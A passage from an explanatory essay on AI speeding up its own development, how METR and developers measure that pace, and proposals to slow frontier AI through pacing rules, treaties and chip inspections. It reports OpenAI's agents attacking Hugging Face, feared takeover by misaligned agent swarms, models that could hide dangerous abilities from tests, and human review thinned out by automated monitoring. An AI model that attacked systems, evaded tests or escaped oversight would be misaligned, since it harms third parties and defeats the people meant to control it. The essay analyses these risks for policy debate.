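(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI made every researcher ten times as productive but the supply of computing power stayed the same, progress would be only 3.5 times as fast, because the researchers could not test all their ideas. They would also have to wait for experiments to finish, such as a three-month training run, although better researchers may learn to get the same answer from a smaller run.

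Human review is another bottleneck. Suppose 10% of a job is checking what AI agents produce, and people must do that part. If agents do the other 90% ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could make it no more than ten times as fast. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished and still need substantial correction, so checking takes real effort.

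But a company can remove this bottleneck by checking less, giving up some control for speed. At Anthropic, software already does most of the checking. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Monitoring software picked out roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them.

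Some tests suggest that AI still runs out of good ideas quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain in speed had taken human contestants about $2,500 worth of labour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a highly refined entry. The two best models gained about 1% and 1.5%. On budgets above $3,300, no model was better value than a human, though newer models may do better.

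### What developers and METR measured in 2026

Nobody has reliable values for *a* and *b*, but developers and evaluators have published evidence on how much of the research AI does and how fast models are improving.

Anthropic uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI to rate AI's role in its research, from no involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

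Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Even an accurate figure would measure work rather than progress, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still contribute few of the ideas that make the next model better.

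METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. In Greenblatt's growth model, a real twelvefold gain for every researcher would have made progress almost four times as fast, even without extra computing power.

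The estimate of 1.9 depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic would also have bought more computing power for experiments once AI made its researchers more productive, and calculates that AI therefore accounts for less than half of the acceleration. However, if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful, AI also indirectly caused part of the acceleration attributed to that computing power.

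The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may instead have come from training models to reason at length. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused that. If Anthropic's speed-up was the same change arriving later, it was a one-time increase in pace and is little evidence of whether progress will keep accelerating.

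The best-known measure of pace is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do mostly software-related tasks and records how long they take. Then it has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve of the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

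where *t* is the time a person needs, *s* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

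Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the doubling time less than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increasing the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

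A bigger problem is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth.

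Models also do worse on the everyday work of an AI company. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on this work was about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs writing code to run models for users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that popular extrapolations of METR's chart overstate real ability more than thirtyfold. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and insiders would finish it faster. Naam is persuasive about how much AI can do today, but OpenAI's figures are rising quickly. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of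 the two-to-four-hour tasks.

OpenAI's pretraining loss, the third measure of pace, is further from practical work. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that actually came next, the loss over *N* fragments is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

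AI may not have caused most of this change. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only "in a smaller part" to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that delayed improvements then arrived together. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement itself produced the bend.

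Loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, a large part of training, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

These measurements show that AI is improving quickly and now does a substantial share of the work, but not that *a* is greater than *b*. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

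### What a year of rule-making costs

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold during a 12-month rule-making and about a hundredfold in 24 months. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, after one year. After two years it would be about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of work. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, the horizon would grow about eightfold or thirteenfold in the first year.

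Real delays can be longer. The EU's AI Act took about 32 months to go from proposal to political agreement, long enough for a more than four-hundredfold increase at the current rate. The trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for that long, but a rule written around what today's models can do will probably be out of date when it takes effect.

Such delays do less harm when a law gives officials a power to act instead of listing specific dangerous abilities. Governments can use powers they already have quickly. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 relied on an existing law and took effect the same day. These powers only help if officials notice a problem in time, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes both evaluation methods and governance as struggling to keep pace with AI.

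The time horizon measures how hard a software task a model can complete. The harm a model could do also depends on what it tends to do, what it has access to and how good the safeguards are, so a hundredfold increase in task length would not mean a hundredfold increase in danger. For example, a model that can do a month's programming may harm nobody if it is confined to a sealed computer, while a simple coding agent with access to a company's database could delete it in a moment. The measure is also an average over many kinds of task, so a model with a modest horizon could still be unusually good at helping someone make a weapon.

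The risks of AI may not rise steadily as models improve. OpenAI says it could not have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. A year's progress might therefore add little risk, or it might bring a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development. Faster development leaves less time between discovering an effect and depending on the technology that causes it.

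### Unwilling, too late or unable

People who say that AI development has escaped human control may mean that people could intervene but don't, that they could intervene only after the harm has happened, or that they can no longer intervene.

Most of the evidence from 2026 belongs to the first case. OpenAI could have kept its cybersecurity tests switched off on 7 July. Congress could have passed a law. The American and Chinese governments could each order the companies in their territory to stop training new models, since frontier development still depends on large data centres that need electricity and chips. They may have reasons not to, including fear of each other, but a government that is unwilling to stop development is still able to.

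The second case depends on whether people can notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm becomes irreversible. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after the attack had ended, but Hugging Face could recover. If AI speeds up its own development, harm may become irreversible sooner, while the human response, which includes meetings and court hearings, takes about as long as before. People can shorten their response time by preparing, for example by deciding in advance who may order a halt and on what evidence.

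In the third case, no order would work, however early it came. This is already true of models whose weights the public has downloaded, but not of frontier development as a whole. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described how that could change if models improved themselves at a pace limited only by computing power. Rare cases of misalignment could then become more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control of the systems.

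Informed people disagree about how soon AI development could outrun human decisions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz considers a point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely, and thinks companies or governments could still gain time by acting together. Christiano's call for a pause also assumes that someone could still carry one out.

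### Losing influence by degrees

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also pass from the first case to the third without a takeover or any single disaster. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, who can strike, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in all these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

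The process doesn't require an AI system that seeks power. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its decisions because officials can't keep up with the volume. People may formally stay in charge, like the Starbucks Korea managers who approved a promotion without opening the attachments. Losses in one area also make the others worse. As wages shrink, ordinary people have less money to spend on political campaigns, and the owners of AI gain more influence over the laws that might have protected wages.

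AI systems that reliably serve their users would help prevent this, but they wouldn't remove the competition. People could ask their own AI to warn them, negotiate for them and tell them how to vote. But a perfectly loyal adviser might correctly tell each company that it will go bankrupt unless it replaces its workers. People would still have to agree on a rule that binds all the companies, which is the same coordination problem that AI developers face over how fast to move.

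Another reply is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. This is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live in countries whose governments still depend on other people's work and taxes, and there has been no democracy that could do without the work and taxes of nearly all its citizens.

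Slow change should also leave time to react. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for it, for instance by tracking the share of national income that goes to human workers. But a fall in that share would not prove that people were losing political power, and whoever gains from each step has a reason to defend it. The lack of a clear threshold is a weakness because it makes the argument hard to refute. It also means people might not agree that anything had gone wrong until their votes and strikes no longer had any effect.

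The closest historical evidence comes from states that depend on oil. Several Gulf monarchies get most of their revenue from it, need little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government. Norway also earns a lot from oil but remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had elections, unions and independent courts long before it found its first large oil field in 1969, so voters could decide who would own the oil and how to use the money. If AI has similar effects, people will have a better chance of deciding who owns and governs it while employers and governments still need their work.

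## Proposals to slow development jointly, and the case against them

Some people want to slow AI development while it is still possible, but they disagree about how many parties have to act together. A company can delay its own work without asking anyone. A common limit on American companies would probably need a law, and a worldwide limit would need the United States and China to agree.

### Dario Amodei's plan for pacing

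Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most widely discussed plan on 12 September 2026. He wants developers to continue training better models, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up. He says he changed his mind that summer because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet.

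His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei expects them to need their governments' help, partly because of competition law.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

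Developers could agree on checkpoints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before going further. Companies could also limit how much computation they use for training, what kinds of training they do, or how far they let AI improve AI.

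Amodei would start with a limited agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, ranging from a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, which he suggested to the UN Security Council, to a full pause. In between, according to The Indian Express, both countries would test powerful models before release and might later agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. Amodei thinks a full pause is unlikely because governments would struggle to check one another's compliance.

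Amodei also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in informative ways, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair point about researchers, but legislators could have used a pause in 2023, when the EU's negotiators were still working out rules for general-purpose models.

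### A legal speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei followed up his plan with an outline for American legislation. The table lists the outline's five principles alongside the steps Anthropic has taken on its own, as reported by InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
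|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training and internal use, as well as before release | Has begun assessing training and internal use |
| Tests by a government agency or licensed testers, with a power to block unsafe models | Lets outsiders test its models, but they cannot block one |
| Embedded evaluators | Has admitted some |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors | Is trying a 14-day wait, which exempts safety work |
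| No training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds unless safeguards improve too | Has delayed its next model and held back general release of new frontier models |

Few companies would have to comply if Congress adopted the thresholds that Anthropic proposed in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

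The waiting period is the most original part of the outline. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait slows development proportionally more when each generation of models takes less time to build. Suppose a developer needs six months for each generation and cannot start the next one until the wait is over. A 14-day wait makes each generation take about 8% longer, and a 90-day wait about 50% longer. If AI cut the work to one month, the 90-day wait would make each generation take about four months instead of one.

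Under a 90-day wait, a developer in this example could produce at most about four generations a year, however good its AI became. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, it could produce up to 26. Either wait would have a smaller effect than these limits suggest, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait.

The delay to Anthropic's next model was probably a bigger sacrifice for the company than its other voluntary steps. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's latest rate, AI's time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the company's shares rose 15.9%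 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Three rivals supported Amodei's September plan almost immediately but committed to little of it. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the three endorsed "variations" of the proposal.

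None of them said how much slower they would go. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It may have trained them before Hassabis spoke, so the releases don't prove that he was insincere, but they show that his endorsement required little of the company. OpenAI has since gone a little further. It has proposed using pretraining loss to measure the pace of development, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, and it repeated Amodei's call for guardrails after his November essay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). A shared measure could help companies agree on a limit, but they would still have to decide what it should be.

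### Calls for a halt

The Future of Life Institute organised the first prominent call for a moratorium in March 2023. Its open letter asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and called on governments to force them to if they did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer stopped, and Musk registered an AI company, xAI, the same month the letter was published.

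Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed making a pause depend on test results instead of the calendar. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and tell the others, who would pause related work. They would all resume once they had studied the problem and put adequate safeguards in place. The scheme could be voluntary, set out in an agreement between developers, run through a shared auditor or required by law. It interrupts only work that looks dangerous, but it relies on the tests, so a model that hid a dangerous ability from them would not trigger a pause.

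In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached consensus.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar idea into a bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to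 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. An American law would not bind developers in China, so several researchers have drafted treaties.

### What a treaty would have to settle

Treaty drafters usually propose limiting the computation used in training, because it is easier to measure than a model's abilities. The strictest detailed draft came in November 2025 from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned against superintelligence. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitored many smaller ones. A milder draft, by Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues, would allow training above a threshold but require a network of national AI safety institutes to audit it. The network could order a pause if the danger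 was unacceptable.

A fixed cap gets weaker over time because researchers learn to train better models with the same computation. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If *C* is the cap and *t* the number of months since it took effect, a developer at the cap can achieve what would originally have taken

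*C* × 2^(*t*/8).

After three years, a developer obeying a cap of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what once took about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU's threshold. The parties could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. MIRI's draft therefore also bans some research into more efficient training. Such research is much harder to detect than a large data centre. Finke (2026) accepts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation would slow progress but not stop it.

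The parties would also have to decide how to respond to cheating, and Finke describes two options. Governments could impose sanctions or complain to the UN Security Council, as they do when other treaties are breached, though the United States and China can both veto action there. Or they could build chips that need a digital key from the other side to keep working, so that either could shut down its rival's development. No such system exists. Finke thinks that until one does, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, which might not be enough if it believed cheating would bring lasting supremacy.

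Ending an agreement has received less attention than starting one. Finke examined eight cases, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. None included a condition for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions mainly covered early withdrawal by member countries. That omission matters more for AI, because most supporters of a limit want to lift it once development is safe.

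Each obvious way to end the limit has a drawback:

- A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race again.
- A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might reject its view of the risk or dislike giving it so much power.
- A list of technical problems to solve would be clearer, but companies might find solutions that met the wording without reducing the danger.

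Finke recommends combining a fixed period with expert judgement. The countries would create an organisation at the start, and when the period ended, it would specify the conditions for resuming development safely. Deciding those conditions is the hardest question, and waiting lets people answer it when they know more about AI. A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The others could therefore start building before a country outside the agreement caught up.

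### How inspectors could check

A government that limits its own companies needs to know that its rival has done the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could check. Inspectors would start with the chips that large training runs need. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them, install cameras to make sure none were removed, and track new ones from the factory.

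Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from somewhere else.

Next, inspectors would decide which data centres to watch. They might have to visit fairly small ones, because developers can increasingly spread a large training run across many sites. A cheating government might combine several sites with about 5,000 chips each.

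Inspectors who knew where the chips were would still have to check what they were used for. Data centres could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both countries trusted. If the results matched, the inspectors could subtract the declared work from the chips' total available time and check whether enough was left for a forbidden training run. They would need to account for almost all of that time. If a data centre had 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unexplained 1% of their time would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days.

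A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together.

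Employees can reveal what cameras and logs don't record. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed UN inspectors a large collection of documents and admitted more about its biological weapons. Kamel returned to Iraq the following year and was killed within days. An AI treaty would have to protect informants from punishment, if necessary by letting them and their families live abroad, and give them a confidential way to reach inspectors.

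The table gives Scher and Thiergart's view, from late 2024, of what inspectors could use immediately and what still needed work.

| Step | Possible with existing methods | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Count and locate chips | Inspections, cameras | Secure chips that report their location |
| Inspect data centres | Visits to declared sites | Reliable ways to find hidden ones |
| Monitor training | Slow connections between groups of chips, with minor modifications | Computers both sides trust, secure processors that check each chip's work |
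| Learn from employees | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little |

Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, but only if their leaders wanted an agreement badly enough to open their data centres to inspectors. Most less intrusive methods still needed years of research. A government that doesn't fund this research until it wants a treaty will therefore have to accept more foreign inspectors.

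Checking a speed limit on self-improvement would be harder still. The New Indian Express contrasts it with 1970s arms agreements, which limited missiles that satellites could count, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A waiting period avoids part of the problem because evaluators inside a company could check whether anyone had used a new model for research before the period ended. Amodei's plan puts such evaluators inside American companies, but China would have to admit them too.

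### Whether slowing down would help China

President Trump rejected the plan within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He has since agreed with Xi Jinping that some guardrails are needed.

Amodei also worries about China catching up, and doesn't want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones keep advancing. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres abroad, and stop its companies from copying American models cheaply by training on their answers. In TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he says a larger lead would give democracies "breathing room". He hopes that widening the lead over three to five years would also make China more willing to negotiate.

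The size of the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, limits how much time this can add for safety work. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, China would catch up after 14 months. The Americans would have made seven months of progress by then, so they would have gained seven months for safety work, less than the year or two Amodei wants. Unless export controls work very well, he needs China to slow down as well. His plan could gain somewhat more time than this if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since slower American progress would then slow them too.

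China has little reason to help on these terms. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to the newsletter writer Alberto. The newspaper has an interest in opposing chip controls, but Amodei openly asks for both American supremacy and Chinese cooperation. The New Indian Express makes a related criticism, using the game theory of Roussel and colleagues. In their model, a lagging state stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore achieve more than another export ban, although a government that distrusts the United States may also distrust its evidence.

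Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* takes up a different complaint, that of countries outside the race, and argues that risks on this scale need rules with wider support. It proposes that the UN start work on verification and that the countries most exposed to biological attacks and hacking have a central role in setting standards. This would make the rules more legitimate, but the United States and China would still have to let inspectors in.

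### What competition law allows

Competition law normally prohibits rivals from agreeing to produce less. Under the American Sherman Act, courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements but treat others, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal without considering their benefits. An agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly could fall into this second group. The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that even a compelling safety reason would make it legal.

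An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, claiming that cheap work would be dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. AI developers who defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would be making a similar argument, though with better evidence of danger than the engineers had.

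Companies have legally safer options, though none would let them agree on a pace of development. They could fund safety research together while each set its own timetable, and an existing law on joint research partly protects such projects. Huijts thinks companies in Europe could discuss common safety standards if this did not make it harder for new competitors to enter the market or grow.

Amodei has therefore asked the government to mediate or to waive the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every developer, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The November outline takes this approach, which would also bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement.

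Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks replies that the leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down, and that fear of lawsuits already gives them a reason to build safe models. But a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep developers liable for the harm they cause and add rules that apply before harm occurs, a combination Zvi Mowshowitz also supports.

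### Who would set the pace

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, which cannot afford the same lawyers and auditors. Much of this objection does not apply to Anthropic's June proposal, whose thresholds would exempt a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget. A waiting period for models more advanced than any existing one would also slow the leading companies more than those behind them. But a company that grew past the thresholds would have to meet standards that its largest rivals had helped to write.

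Other large companies share the suspicion. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called Trump in August and persuaded him to abandon a proposed industry regulator, because they thought it would entrench the three leading developers. Musk endorsed Amodei's plan a few weeks later. The column also says that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March weakens the theory that the company controls its regulators.

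Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he is the wrong person to set the pace. Amodei runs the company that is winning the race, and Karpf observes that he was not worried enough to postpone its stock-market listing. Karpf also expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually seek jobs at the companies they examine. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He wants the government to enforce the rules, including existing ones that the Federal Trade Commission could use more aggressively. Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection, since an agency could block a model without its developer's consent, but Amodei would still have influence over the content of the rules.

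Officials given this power could also misuse it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the people who would hold its off switch. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that an international body could impose foreign limits on what AI may say. Negotiators could reduce this danger by restricting the body to computation and safety tests, and by letting companies appeal its orders. These protections would weaken under a very strict treaty. If inspectors had to monitor small groups of chips and forbid certain research, they would need access to many universities and businesses that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

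### What a delay could cost

Slowing AI down could also delay medicines. Amodei says he opposes a complete ban because it would mean losing medical breakthroughs. His father died of hepatitis C a few years before a new drug raised the cure rate from about 40% to 95%.

A rough calculation shows when a delay would be worth this cost. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that delaying AI by one year postponed treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, so that 6 million more people died. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay would still save lives on average as long as it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than

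6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone would need the delay to remove only about one seventieth of that danger for it to be worthwhile. The delay is much harder to justify if it achieves nothing or lets a more reckless developer take the lead. Supporters and opponents can therefore agree on the value of new medicines and still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about what a year of safety research would accomplish.

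A narrower limit would sacrifice fewer benefits. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models during a waiting period, though they would miss any improvements the next model could have offered. Even MIRI's draft treaty would preserve today's useful applications.

### The view that pacing is too weak

Sanders compares pacing to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a 90-day wait would prevent dozens of generations of models in a year but still allow four, and the rule doesn't limit how much better each one could be.

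Amodei's other principles are meant to deal with this by blocking models whose safeguards don't match their abilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's development, think that approach will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. Companies might then continue much as before, with official approval. Their argument favours a ban that doesn't depend on judging each model. But a ban on superintelligence has the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide which training runs would produce it. A low cap on computation is easier to apply, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

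Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei says he will make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests putting his five principles into a bill and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. The new Congress could do that from January.
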